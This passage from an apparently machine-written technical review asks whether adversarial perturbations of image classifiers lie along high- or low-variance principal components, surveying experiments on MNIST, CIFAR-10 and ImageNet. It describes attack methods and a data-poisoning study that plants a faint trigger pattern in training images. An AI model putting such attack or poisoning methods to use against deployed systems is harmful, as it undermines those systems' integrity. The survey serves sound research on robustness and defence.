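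The second test measures how much of an attack lies in the same subspaces. Subspaces that preserved more accuracy also contained a larger share of the perturbation's length for DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and universal perturbations. The same was true for saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a class score. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since the three attacks and the saliency maps all depend on the network's gradients.

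In the third test, Jetley and colleagues confined DeepFool to subspaces spanned by the singular vectors. For MNIST and CIFAR networks, they compared the average length of the resulting perturbation with that of the images' projections onto the subspace. The perturbation was small where the projection was large. In their examples, the perturbation needed was small when the projected image showed a recognisable object and large otherwise.

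Some of that inverse relation is automatic. As singular vectors are added to a subspace, an image's projection onto it can't get shorter, and the shortest path to the boundary within it can't get longer. Even in a random subspace with d of the D dimensions, the projection is about √(d/D) times as long as the image, and a flat boundary is about √(D/d) times as far away as in the full space, so the product of the two lengths stays roughly constant. The informative comparison is between subspaces of equal size, which is possible because Jetley and colleagues built theirs in two orders, starting from either the largest or the smallest singular values.

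The leading singular vectors are also bound to allow small perturbations, because they are derived from small perturbations. But the method does not guarantee that images have much energy along them, which is why the third test supports a link between high energy and vulnerability.

### Image energy and component rank

Every two-class linear classifier passes the first two tests perfectly, whichever principal components its weights favour, so passing them does not show which components a classifier favours. Every DeepFool perturbation for such a classifier is parallel to its weights w, so the SVD returns a single direction. Projecting the images onto this direction leaves every score unchanged, apart from a constant that one can add back. All of the attack lies along the same direction, so the confined margin equals the full margin.

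The two classifiers from the three-direction example differ only in the energy of the projected images:

| | Optimal weights | Weights after one gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (0.02, 0.5, 10) | (2, 0.5, 0.1) |
| Direction that w mostly follows | Low-variance | High-variance |
| Accuracy kept after projection onto w | All | All |
| Share of the perturbation along w | 100% | 100% |
| Share of the data's energy along w | 0.03% | 93% |

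For the optimal classifier, the nearest boundary lies along a direction with almost no energy. The networks that Jetley and colleagues tested instead had nearby boundaries in subspaces that captured recognisable image content.

But a direction can have high energy without being a top principal component. On CIFAR-10, the first 16 components hold about 72% of the variance and the next 496 about 26%. A direction with 1% of its squared length spread evenly over the first 16 and 99% spread evenly over the next 496 has about three times as much variance as an average direction, and nearly half of that variance comes from the 1%. Perturbations along it would fit both the high energy that Jetley and colleagues found and Mouton's finding that the top components contribute very little to perturbations. Testing the claim directly would require writing each singular vector as a sum of principal components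 and seeing which ranks dominate.

Jetley and colleagues' result therefore supports the claim's premise about usefulness better than its premise about variance. The premise about usefulness still needs a qualification, because networks can leave useful directions unused, as those trained on MNIST did at high frequencies.

### Shrinking the images

If networks classify along the directions in which they are vulnerable, removing some of those directions should reduce accuracy and leave the network vulnerable along the rest. Jetley and colleagues tested this with AlexNet, an early ImageNet network that takes images of 227 by 227 pixels. They shrank 2,000 test images, enlarged them back to the original size and measured accuracy. They did the same to adversarial versions of the images, made with DeepFool for the unmodified network, with the perturbations multiplied by factors of up to 10. The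 fooling rate is the percentage of images whose predicted label changes.

| Pixels per side after shrinking | Accuracy | Mean perturbation length before scaling | Fooling rate, original strength | Twice | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (unchanged) | 57.75% | 64.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 53.2 | 32.75% | 77.25% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 46.9 | 35.55% | 58.35% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
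| 120 | 51.75% | 41.9 | 36.15% | 49.80% | 82.95% | 92.90% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 38.0 | 41.65% | 49.25% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

Shrinking the images is a much weaker defence against stronger perturbations. At 100 pixels, it lowers the fooling rate from 100% to 41.65% and accuracy from 57.75% to 48.10%, but the fooling rate rises to 88.30% when the perturbation is ten times as strong. Even then, each pixel value changes by only about one step out of 256. The size of the perturbations alone does not explain their success, because a perturbation in a random direction would have to be almost 400 times as long as the minimal one to cross a flat boundary.

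The perturbations were also not designed for the modified network. When Jetley and colleagues instead ran DeepFool within the directions that remain after shrinking, they found smaller perturbations and said this attack was as effective as before.

The fooling rates at original strength are hard to interpret because they rise as the images get smaller, even though less of the perturbation survives. This may be because shrinking an image can change the prediction by itself. The drop in accuracy at 100 pixels means that shrinking changed the prediction for at least 9.65% of the images, and Jetley and colleagues do not say whether they excluded these images. DeepFool also stops just past the boundary, so almost any change to the image can undo its effect. The steep drop between 227 and 200 pixels is therefore poor evidence that the network is most vulnerable to changes in the finest details.

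Judging roughly from the lengths in the experiment, AlexNet's perturbations favour the high-variance part of the image, but only slightly. Shrinking an image to 100 by 100 pixels leaves 19% as many values. The images keep about 94% of their energy after shrinking, but the perturbations keep only about 35%. Both figures are approximate, because they are ratios of average lengths and because shrinking and enlarging is not an exact projection. They imply that, for the images, energy per dimension is about 67 times as high in the part that survives as in the part that is lost. For the perturbations the ratio is only 2.3, which would put a flat boundary about two thirds as far away along a typical surviving direction as along a typical lost one.

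This is a much weaker preference than the one implied by Guo and colleagues' low-frequency attacks on ImageNet, which suggested that about 40% of the energy lies in 1.6% of the dimensions. The two experiments may have used different networks. Guo and colleagues also searched only low frequencies. If the boundary bends towards the image in those directions, their searches would find it closer than if it were flat, and the 40% estimate would be too high.

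Shrinking the images cannot distinguish the top version of the claim from the middle one. Images of 100 by 100 pixels with three colour channels still have 30,000 dimensions, so they keep nearly all of the first 1,000 principal components.

### Do network weights follow the principal components?

*Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* makes the most direct comparison between a network's weights and principal components. It reported that the weights aligned more closely with the top components after standard training than after adversarial training. The study multiplied the weight vector of each gate, or switch, in its networks by the top 12 principal components of MNIST, which explain half of the variance, and the top 15 of Fashion-MNIST, which explain three quarters. It took larger products as a sign of closer alignment.

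The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The study did not scale the weight vectors to equal length, so a larger product may mean that the vectors are longer, not better aligned. It shows the products only as heat maps, without a summary number or a random baseline. A random direction in MNIST's 784 dimensions would have about 1.5% of its squared length in the top 12 components. The fully connected MNIST network also classified 97.7% of clean test images correctly after standard training but only 66.4% after adversarial training, so some of the difference in alignment could come from comparing a good classifier with a poor one.

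The study's explanation, that PCA minimises the distance from data points to hyperplanes whereas adversarial training increases it, is also doubtful. PCA minimises the distance to the subspace that the top components span, but a gate's hyperplane is perpendicular to its weight vector. If the hyperplane passes through the mean of the data, the average squared distance to it equals the variance along the weight vector, which is greatest when that vector is the top component. In that case, larger distances should go with closer alignment. The study found larger distances but apparently looser alignment, so adversarial training probably moved the hyperplanes away from the centre of the data.

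Salvatore and colleagues compared the components of natural images with those of images that a network confidently assigns to a class, and found a slight trend in the opposite direction. The alignment of the network's images with the components that explain 90% of the variance in natural images was at chance level for standard networks and slightly higher for the most robust ones.

The two trends need not conflict because they concern different kinds of direction. A linear classifier confidently accepts any image far enough along its weight vector, however much the image varies in other directions. The top components of the accepted images therefore mostly describe variation that does not affect the classifier's output, while the gated networks' weight vectors describe variation that changes their output.

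### The influence of architecture

A network's preferred directions depend partly on its architecture, even before training. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) trained networks on artificial images in which a single wave pattern separated the classes and everything else was noise. Each dataset used a different pattern and had 10,000 training images. Modern convolutional networks fitted the training images almost perfectly for every pattern, but for many patterns they did poorly on new images, worse than even a simple linear classifier. Removing the pooling layers, which combine neighbouring values, made performance more even across patterns.

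They then ranked directions by how strongly each architecture tends to respond to them before training. They gave the architecture random weights many times and computed the covariance of its gradients, whose top eigenvectors are the directions with the strongest response. These rankings differ between architectures and do not always run from low to high frequency, so they cannot all match the variance ranking of photographs.

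To test whether these preferences matter for real images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues wrote every CIFAR-10 image in terms of an architecture's preferred directions, then reversed the order of those directions. This only rotates the data, so each principal component keeps its variance and its relation to the classes. The networks still fitted the training images almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was significantly lower than with the original images. If the data alone determined which features a network learns, the rotation should have made no difference.

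A second experiment added a faint pattern that gave away the class of every CIFAR-10 training image but was absent from the test images. When the pattern lay along the first preferred directions, a ResNet-18 relied on it and did very badly on the test images. When it lay along the last ones, the network learned the real features almost as well as usual. The pattern was equally informative and strong in both cases, so neither utility nor variance explains the difference. The experiments measured accuracy, not margins, but they make it unlikely that one could find all of a network's weak directions from its training data.

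The weights also affect which directions adversarial perturbations use. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness (2025)* compares perturbations with a network's leading singular directions, along which its weights amplify an input most. In an ordinary network, the perturbations used all 20 directions examined. In a network whose weights had a few dominant singular values, they concentrated on a few strong directions.

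*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization (2019)* computed the network's most sensitive direction at each image from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the class scores with respect to the pixels. Over 2,000 test images, perturbations aligned more closely with this direction in adversarially trained networks than in normally trained ones. The alignment weakened as the perturbations grew, as one would expect if the Jacobian's linear approximation gets worse farther from the image.

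### Low-rank perturbations

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, argue that adversarial perturbations are inherently low-rank, meaning that a few directions are enough to describe them. Their theoretical argument uses the network's Jacobian, which has one row for each of the C classes. If the network is approximately linear near an image, the minimal perturbation is proportional to the difference between two of these rows, so it lies in a space of at most C dimensions. But the rows change from image to image, so the argument does not limit the number of directions needed to describe perturbations across a dataset. It also does not show whether the data vary much along those directions.

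Liu and colleagues measured a different kind of rank. They applied SVD to each perturbation separately, treating each colour channel as a matrix of pixel values. For 1,000 images, they kept only the top 20% of singular values in perturbations from the Carlini–Wagner attack. The median length was 2.44 for these simplified perturbations and 2.27 for the originals. Removing singular values can only shorten a perturbation, so they presumably strengthened the simplified versions until they fooled the network again. If so, and if the decision boundary is flat, the top 20% of singular values held about 87% of the original energy (squared length).

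That is more concentrated than random noise, but the difference is smaller than it may seem, because the top 20% of singular values in a large square matrix of independent noise already hold about 54% of the energy. More importantly, this kind of rank is unrelated to variance. Every cosine pattern is a vertical wave multiplied by a horizontal one, so uniform brightness, which lies along a high-variance direction, has rank one, and so does the finest checkerboard, which lies along a low-variance direction.

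Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, give better evidence that a few directions matter for each image. They write the effect of each nonlinear layer as a reflection and trace it back to the pixels through the weights of the earlier layers. For their MNIST network, this gives seven directions per image, out of 784 dimensions. Their attack, which used perturbations of up to a tenth of the image's length, succeeded on 28.01% of test images. Removing the seven directions from the perturbations lowered the success rate to 9.20%, while removing seven random directions lowered it only to 25.42%.

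These figures do not mean that two thirds of the perturbations' energy lies in the seven directions. Removing seven random directions takes away less than 1% of the energy on average, yet it undid about 9% of the successful attacks, which suggests that many perturbations had only just crossed the boundary. Johnson and Rim also clipped the images to the permitted pixel range after the removal, which may have undone a few more attacks. Moving the image along the seven directions one at a time was much less effective. Even at up to three times the original length, this changed the prediction for only 7.79% of images, compared with 1.88% for random directions.

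Johnson and Rim note that their directions show where the network amplifies changes, which is not necessarily where the boundary is nearest. They did not compare these directions with principal components. A simple comparison would be to remove the first seven principal components of MNIST from the same perturbations. This would show whether a fixed set of high-variance directions accounts for as much of the attack as directions computed separately for each image.

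## Networks trained on selected principal components

The claim assumes that directions of high variance are the most useful ones. One can test this by removing principal components from the images before training and measuring how well a network classifies what is left. Prach and Lampert did this on CIFAR-10 in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*.

They projected every training and test image onto a chosen set of components, turned the result back into an image, and used this data to train and test two kinds of network. One was an ordinary network with eight convolutional layers, and the other was a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output can never change by more than its input does. This property guarantees that if the highest class score exceeds the next by more than √2 times some radius, no perturbation within that radius can change the prediction. Certified robust accuracy is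 the share of images that the network classifies correctly with this guarantee. They used a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, accuracy on test images | 1-Lipschitz network, certified robust accuracy on training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 2,049–3,072 | 0.02% | 39% | 0% |
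| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% |

Low-variance directions in CIFAR-10 carry a lot of usable signal. Without the first 512 principal components, the images keep only about 2% of their variance, yet the ordinary network still classified 85% of the test images correctly. With only the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance, it classified 39% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. With only the first 16, it fit at least 99% of the training images but classified just 43% of the test images correctly.

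Training a network on 16 components from the top of the ranking gives higher accuracy than training it on 1,024 from the bottom, so a typical top component is far more useful than a typical bottom one. Removing components 513 onwards lowers accuracy only from 94% to 91%, so most of the useful information in their fine detail is also available in the rest of the image.

The 1-Lipschitz networks depend mostly on the components in between, from 17 to 512. Their certified robust accuracy on test images rises from 31% with the first 16 components to 61% with the first 512, and is 62% with all of them. These ranks overlap with the range from 100 to 1,000 in the middle version of the claim, so any nearby boundaries there may well reflect useful patterns, although the Task 4 curve comes from a different dataset.

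Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, report a similar mismatch on TinyImageNet. A nine-layer residual network reached 45% test accuracy on the top components, which explained 90% of the variance, and 55% on the bottom components, which explained 20% (the two sets overlap). The bottom components had no such advantage on datasets whose images have no background, which makes sense because a background can vary a lot without helping to identify the object. The result also depends on the cut-off. On CIFAR-10, the top components do better than the bottom ones if the top set explains 98% of the variance.

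Balestriero and LeCun also calculated how much of the training labels a linear model could fit from the top k components. On TinyImageNet this amount grew in proportion to k, which they interpret as poor alignment between variance and class. The accuracies on test images are better evidence, because randomly assigned labels would on average give the same proportional growth, with every component fitting an equal share by chance.

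These accuracies don't show that a network trained on whole images uses the low-variance signal, because most of the networks had little else to learn from. The mixed set in the table provides stronger evidence. Adding the first 16 components to the last 2,560 raised accuracy only from 85% to 86%, so the network must have relied mainly on the low-variance components even when high-variance ones were available. The normally trained DenseNet-121's failure on blurred images suggests that it also relied on the low-variance signal.

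Prach and Lampert attribute the low certified accuracy on the low-variance sets to the signal being small. This explanation is convincing for the last 1,024 components. If pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, an image's projection onto these components has a typical length of 0.2, and two such projections are typically 0.28 apart. Two images of different classes must be at least 0.28 apart for both to be certified at a radius of 0.14, so many images will have a neighbour from another class that is too close. For components 513 to 3,072, the typical distance is about 2.8, ten times the required distance. Smooth images have much less fine detail than average, but the 9% certified accuracy on this set may also reflect how hard it is for a 1-Lipschitz network to learn from such detail.

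### A tiny feature that gives the label away

Prach and Lampert also proved, by constructing an example dataset, that on some datasets an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a robust one exists, but no learning method can find a robust one without an unrealistic amount of data.

Each input has many large features, each randomly +1 or −1. A randomly chosen rule assigns a label of +1 or −1 to every combination of these features, so knowing the label of one combination gives no information about any other. The last feature equals the label times a small number δ, for example 0.01.

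The number of large features depends on the size of the training set. For 50,000 examples, as in CIFAR-10, the construction uses 22 large features, which gives 4,194,304 combinations. The training set contains at most 1.2% of these combinations.

A learner can classify every test example correctly by checking the sign of the tiny feature. Without that feature, it would have to guess whenever the combination of large features was missing from the training set. High accuracy therefore requires relying on the tiny feature, which puts the decision boundary close to the data. The boundary of the sign-checking classifier is δ away from every input. An attacker who moves an input by δ can set the tiny feature to zero, which leaves the learner with only the combinations it has seen. Averaged over all possible rules, the learner's robust accuracy is at most 50.6%. Someone who knew the rule could apply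 it to the signs of the large features and withstand any perturbation shorter than 1.

In this dataset, the tiny feature has a variance of 0.0001, while each large feature has a variance of 1. The tiny feature is therefore practically the last principal component, and the lowest version of the claim holds. The example also shows that a feature's usefulness depends on the amount of data. The large features determine the label completely, but they are nearly useless with only 50,000 examples.

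CIFAR-10 resembles this construction only in part. The first 16 components behave like the large features, since a network can fit the training images from them but generalizes poorly. Components 17 to 512 have no counterpart in the construction, because they are large enough for robust classification and do generalize. When Prach and Lampert removed them and trained on only the first 16 components and those after 512, the gap between ordinary and robust learning widened. The ordinary network's test accuracy fell from 94% to 86%, while the 1-Lipschitz network's certified accuracy fell from 62% to 35%.

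The theorem suggests that more data should help, and doubling the number of CIFAR-10 training images did raise certified robust accuracy by about five percentage points.

In another experiment, they trained the same 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 twice, changing only a constant in the loss. The loss divides the class scores by their standard deviation plus this constant. With a constant of 0, the size of the scores doesn't affect the loss, so the network can use arbitrarily faint signals. It reached 93.2% accuracy and 0.0% certified robust accuracy. With a constant of 0.1, small scores are penalised, and because a 1-Lipschitz network cannot amplify its input, it needs larger features. Accuracy fell to 76.8% and certified robust accuracy rose to 61.7%. The data's principal components were the same both times, so they alone cannot determine how close the decision boundary is to the inputs.

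### Signals planted in the last components

A low-variance direction that carries no information about the classes can still make a network vulnerable. In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) tried to make fairly robust classifiers vulnerable without reducing their accuracy.

For a linear classifier this is simple. Suppose the unit vector u is perpendicular to every natural image, so u·x = 0. Replacing the weights w with w + ku leaves every score unchanged, but the distance to the boundary becomes

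|w·x| / ‖w + ku‖,

which shrinks towards zero as k grows. Tanay and colleagues used the last principal component of MNIST as u, in a classifier that separates 3s from 7s. As they raised k from 0 to 100, the error rate stayed at 2.0% while the classifier became vulnerable to smaller and smaller perturbations.

They then edited the first layer of a four-layer SVHN network so that it responded strongly to the last 32 of the 3,072 principal components. Accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the median length of an adversarial perturbation fell from 1.5 to 0.067.

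A third experiment changed the training data instead of the weights. A picture of an apple was reduced to the components that hold the last 0.5% of the variance in CIFAR-10. The resulting faint pattern was added to some of the training images, all labeled with the same target class. The 16-layer wide residual networks trained on this data assigned test images containing the pattern to the target class. With the pattern in half of the training data, accuracy on clean images averaged 94.9%, compared with 95.2% for a normally trained network. Corrupting 0.1% of the data was enough to create the weakness, though at 0.01% the pattern became much less effective.

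Tanay and colleagues conclude that low-variance components in the data are "a sufficient condition" for adversarial vulnerabilities. If this means that every network trained on such data has very close boundaries, the original SVHN network is a counterexample. It learned from the same images, with the same low-variance components, and fooling it took perturbations 22 times as long. Low-variance components make a very vulnerable network possible, but the network must also respond strongly to them. Here that response came from edited weights or from labels tied to the planted pattern. Ordinary training doesn't push a network to respond to a direction that carries no signal, although the fine detail in CIFAR-10 may carry some.

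A weakness of this kind should also be visible in the perturbations. If the boundary is flat and the edit did not affect the margins along other components, the drop from 1.5 to 0.067 means that the 32 edited components hold about 99.8% of the minimal perturbation's squared length. In all three ordinary SVHN networks that Mouton's decomposition covered, each of the lowest components held only a small share. So ordinary networks do not seem to have a weakness like the planted one.

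### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer a more general explanation that does not refer to high-variance directions. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled −1 and +1, a feature is useful if its product with the label is positive on average, and non-robust if small perturbations to the image can destroy that correlation. Ordinary training favours useful features whether or not they are robust, so networks learn to rely on non-robust features, and adversarial perturbations reverse them.

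Their main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns that help classify ordinary images. For each training image, they chose a target class and computed a small perturbation that made a normally trained network predict it. They then labelled the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, because a picture that clearly shows a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

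| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the more demanding test. If every dog image is labeled "cat", for example, the visible shape of a dog predicts "cat" during training and misleads the network on the test images. The network can do well only by learning from the perturbations, and it reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With random targets, the visible content is uninformative instead of misleading, and a small part of the accuracy may come from robust features, because a perturbation can also slightly strengthen the robust features of the target class.

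The experiment shows that perturbations contain useful signal, but it does not show that every adversarial example depends on that signal. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network cannot learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. The edited SVHN network fits that description. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues measured usefulness only in supervised image classification, and re-examines non-robust features in other kinds of learning.

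It is tempting to equate non-robust features with low-variance components. For a feature that measures an image's position along a single direction, one can work out how the two are related. Let σ be the standard deviation of the data along that direction and ρ the average product of feature and label. A perturbation of length ε changes the feature by at most ε/σ, so the correlation that survives an attack is

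ρ − ε/σ.

The feature is non-robust if ρσ is at most ε. Since ρ cannot exceed 1, every direction with a standard deviation σ below ε is non-robust. A direction with high variance can also be non-robust, because for equally common classes ρσ is half the distance between the class means, which can be small even when the variance is large.

A nonlinear feature can be sensitive to small changes even along a high-variance direction. For example, if the correct label alternates every 0.1 units along the top principal component, a feature that follows this pattern predicts the label perfectly, but moving an input 0.1 units along that component reverses the prediction.

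Ilyas and colleagues do connect vulnerability to variance in a theorem about two normally distributed classes with the same covariance. They calculate how much an attacker can raise the loss when longer perturbations carry a larger penalty. If s is the variance along a principal axis and C sets the size of the penalty, that axis contributes

(Cs / (Cs − 1))² − 1.

This is 3 for Cs = 2 but 0.02 for Cs = 100, so low-variance axes contribute most. For a fixed total variance, the model is least vulnerable when every direction has equal variance. However, the formula does not contain the class means, so an axis that separates the classes contributes as much as one with the same variance that doesn't. This is because the loss measures how well the model fits the data, not how often it picks the wrong class. The theorem therefore gives only indirect support to the lowest version of the claim.

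The relabelling experiment could be adapted to test which components carry the non-robust signal. One would keep only the part of each perturbation that lies in the top, middle or lowest band, then train a new network on the relabelled images.

### Removing low-variance components as a defence

If networks were vulnerable only along low-variance directions, removing those directions from every input would eliminate the vulnerability. In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) tested this on the 784-pixel images in MNIST. They kept the top principal components, trained a new classifier on them and projected every later input onto the same components.

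Their reasoning matches the earlier three-direction example. A linear classifier needs a large weight to use a low-variance component, and an attacker can exploit that weight with a small perturbation. They confirmed this trend in a linear support vector machine (SVM), where many low-variance components had large weights. But the first principal component had the largest weight of all, because it was closely aligned with the difference between the class means. Since the SVM's boundary is flat, the component with the most variance was also the single component along which the smallest change would reach the boundary.

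The next table shows the results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, against an attacker who knows about the defence. The last column combines the network's accuracy without an attack with the share of correctly classified images that the attack caused it to misclassify.

| Classifier | Components kept | Accuracy without attack | Length of perturbation | Images fooled | Accuracy under attack |
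|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | All 784 | 91.5% | 0.5 | 99.0% | 1% |
| Linear SVM | 80 | 90.6% | 0.5 | 19.8% | 73% |
| Network | All 784 | 97.5% | 1.0 | About 65% | 34% |
| Network | 40 | 96.7% | 1.0 | 29.5% | 68% |
| Network | All 784 | 97.5% | 1.5 | About 90% | 10% |
| Network | 40 | 96.7% | 1.5 | 63.8% | 35% |

The defence helps the linear classifier a great deal and the network much less. Perturbations of up to 1.5 fooled the original network on 90% of images, compared with up to 2.16 for the network trained on 40 components, which is about 1.4 times as long. If a fixed network with a flat boundary were equally sensitive to all 784 components, removing 744 of them would make the necessary perturbation 4.4 times as long. Either the original network was disproportionately sensitive to the top 40 components, or the new network became more sensitive to them when trained without the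 others.

The SVM results also show the effect of removing only the lowest band. The first 331 components hold 99% of the variance in MNIST, so keeping only these removes that band. Perturbations of length 1.0, computed for the original SVM, still succeeded on 56.7% of images after the removal. When Bhagoji and colleagues kept only 80 components, the rate fell to 3.4%. Much of the attack must therefore have depended on components 81 to 331, which lie above the lowest band. However, these perturbations were at least twice as long as most images required, so a small remaining part may have been enough to cause an error.

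Training can also discourage a network from using low-variance components without discarding them. Bhagoji and colleagues multiplied each component's coefficient by its variance before training, so that the network needed an even larger weight to use a low-variance component. A single-step attack of length 1.0 then fooled the network on 17.1% of images, compared with 41.4% without a defence and 16.7% for a network trained on 40 components. Accuracy on clean images was 97.3%, slightly better than with 40 components.

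Bhagoji and colleagues found only a marginal benefit for a convolutional network. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this in a cleaner comparison, in which they projected MNIST images onto the top components, converted them back to images and trained a convolutional network on them. It was no more robust than one trained on the original images. Carlini and Wagner did reproduce the benefit for fully connected networks. Fooling a network trained on 25 components took perturbations nearly three times as large as fooling one trained on all 784. But almost any unprotected convolutional network was more robust than the 25-component network.

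MNIST is unusual for this test because, as Carlini and Wagner point out, its last components consist mostly of the black border pixels. The last 74 hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Removing them takes away empty directions like those Tanay and colleagues exploited, whereas CIFAR-10's low-variance components contain information about the classes. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so it may be less able to develop large weights for the border alone. That could explain why the removal helps only fully connected networks.

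Evidence from other images also suggests that discarding low-variance components does not cure adversarial vulnerability. On CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz network had a certified robust accuracy of 61% with only the first 512 principal components and 62% with all of them. Its training already discourages the use of faint signals, so an ordinary network might benefit more. However, DeepFool remained effective against AlexNet, an ordinary network, after shrinking had removed the finest detail from the images. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* reports that adding PCA to adversarially trained networks reduced their accuracy on both clean and attacked images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

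### Sparse components

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, compared ordinary PCA with sparse PCA, in which each high-variance direction involves only a few pixels. In their MNIST experiments, about 5% of each sparse component's weights were nonzero. They projected the images onto 100 to 200 components of either kind and trained a small fully connected network on the coefficients. The two versions were almost equally accurate on clean images.

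Networks trained on sparse PCA components were much more robust to attack than those trained on ordinary PCA components. When the fast gradient sign method changed each MNIST pixel by up to 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At 0.2, it was near chance with ordinary PCA and around 70% with sparse PCA. Sparse PCA also had a clear advantage on greyscale CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and frogs. Keeping more components made both kinds of network slightly less robust.

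The ordinary PCA results show that a network can remain vulnerable after low-variance directions are removed. The network receives only the coefficients of the top 100 to 200 components, so an attack can change its prediction only by changing those coefficients. However, the attacks allowed large changes to the images. A change of 0.2 in every pixel of an MNIST image has a Euclidean length of 5.6, far larger than the changes in Bhagoji and colleagues' experiments. Steunou and colleagues did not include a network trained on the full images, so their comparison cannot show how much either projection helped.

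Steunou and colleagues explain the advantage of sparse components with the margin formula for linear classifiers, arguing that sparsity reduces the size of the combined weights. But shrinking all the weights also shrinks the score, which leaves the distance to the decision boundary unchanged. As they acknowledge, the argument works only if the score does not shrink along with the weights.

Much of the effect probably comes from measuring perturbations by the largest change to any pixel. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, a component of unit length spread evenly over all 784 pixels can shift by 28ε, while one spread evenly over 39 pixels can shift by only about 6ε. If the perturbation's Euclidean length is fixed instead, both can shift by the same amount. This agrees with the MNIST results, where the two versions performed similarly under small perturbations of fixed Euclidean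 length and their performance diverged only as the perturbations grew.

Ordinary PCA retains the most variance possible for a given number of components, so sparse PCA cannot retain more. If discarding low-variance directions had made these networks robust, ordinary PCA should have worked at least as well.

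## Boundaries that lie off the data manifold

The main rival to the high-variance explanation is that the nearest decision boundaries lie in directions along which natural images vary little or not at all. The training images barely constrain the boundary in those directions, so it can end up very close to the data without reducing accuracy. Supporters of this view disagree mostly about why the boundary ends up so close to the data.

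### How a boundary tilts

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, described the simplest case. Each image is a point in a plane, with horizontal position x and height z. One class sits at x = −1 and the other at x = 1. Every image has z = 0, so the data vary only from left to right. The vertical line x = 0 separates the classes with a margin of 1.

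Rotating that line about the origin by an angle θ changes no image's class, because the line still crosses the horizontal axis only at the origin. But the weight vector becomes (cos θ, sin θ), and the distance from either class to the line shrinks to cos θ.

| Tilt | Full margin | Margin along x | Margin along z | Share of the minimal perturbation's squared length along z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | No boundary | 0% |
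| 45° | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 84.3° | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 99% |
| 89.4° | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 99.99% |

Tilting the boundary could explain why margins along the top principal components predict test accuracy much better than the ordinary input margin does. Tilting changes the input margin but doesn't change the accuracy or the margin along the direction in which images vary.

If the data vary slightly along z, tilting changes some predictions. For normally distributed data, let r be the standard deviation along z divided by the one along x. Tilting the boundary from θ₁ to θ₂ then changes the predicted class of a fraction

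(1/π) [arctan(r tan θ₂) − arctan(r tan θ₁)]

of the images. With r = 0.001, a tilt from 9° to 81° changes 0.2% of the predictions, while a typical image ends up at about 16% of its former distance from the boundary.

Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. They trained linear support vector machines (SVMs) to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, using seven levels of regularisation (a penalty on large weights). They then measured the angle between each SVM's weight vector and the line joining the two class means. The angle was about 4° with the strongest regularisation and 83° with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level.

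They also split the space perpendicular to that line into 27 blocks of 29 principal components. The most accurate SVM weighted each block roughly in proportion to the standard deviation of the images within it. With less regularisation, the weights shifted towards low-variance blocks, training error approached zero and test error rose. None of the SVMs tilted into the last five blocks, which have no variance, because an SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of training images and so has no component in a direction where none of the images has one.

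Tanay and Griffin suspect that deep networks overfit in a similar way. Their evidence is mostly that the perturbations for weakly regularised SVMs look like the fine noise that fools deep networks. They also found that regularisation can fail. With regularisation chosen for accuracy, an SVM trained on whitened digits misclassified only 1.5% of the test images, yet perturbations of length about 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it. Rounding errors had left slight variance in components that should have had none, and whitening magnified it enormously. A penalty on weights therefore prevents tilting only if the size of a weight reflects distance in pixels, which is not generally true in the later layers of a deep network.

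If ordinary training leaves the boundary tilted, adversarial training may straighten it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) proposes this conjecture to explain why adversarial examples lie closer to the image manifold after training with stronger attacks. The conjecture fits the finding by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues that adversarial training increases margins most at high frequencies, where images vary least.

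### Weights that training leaves alone

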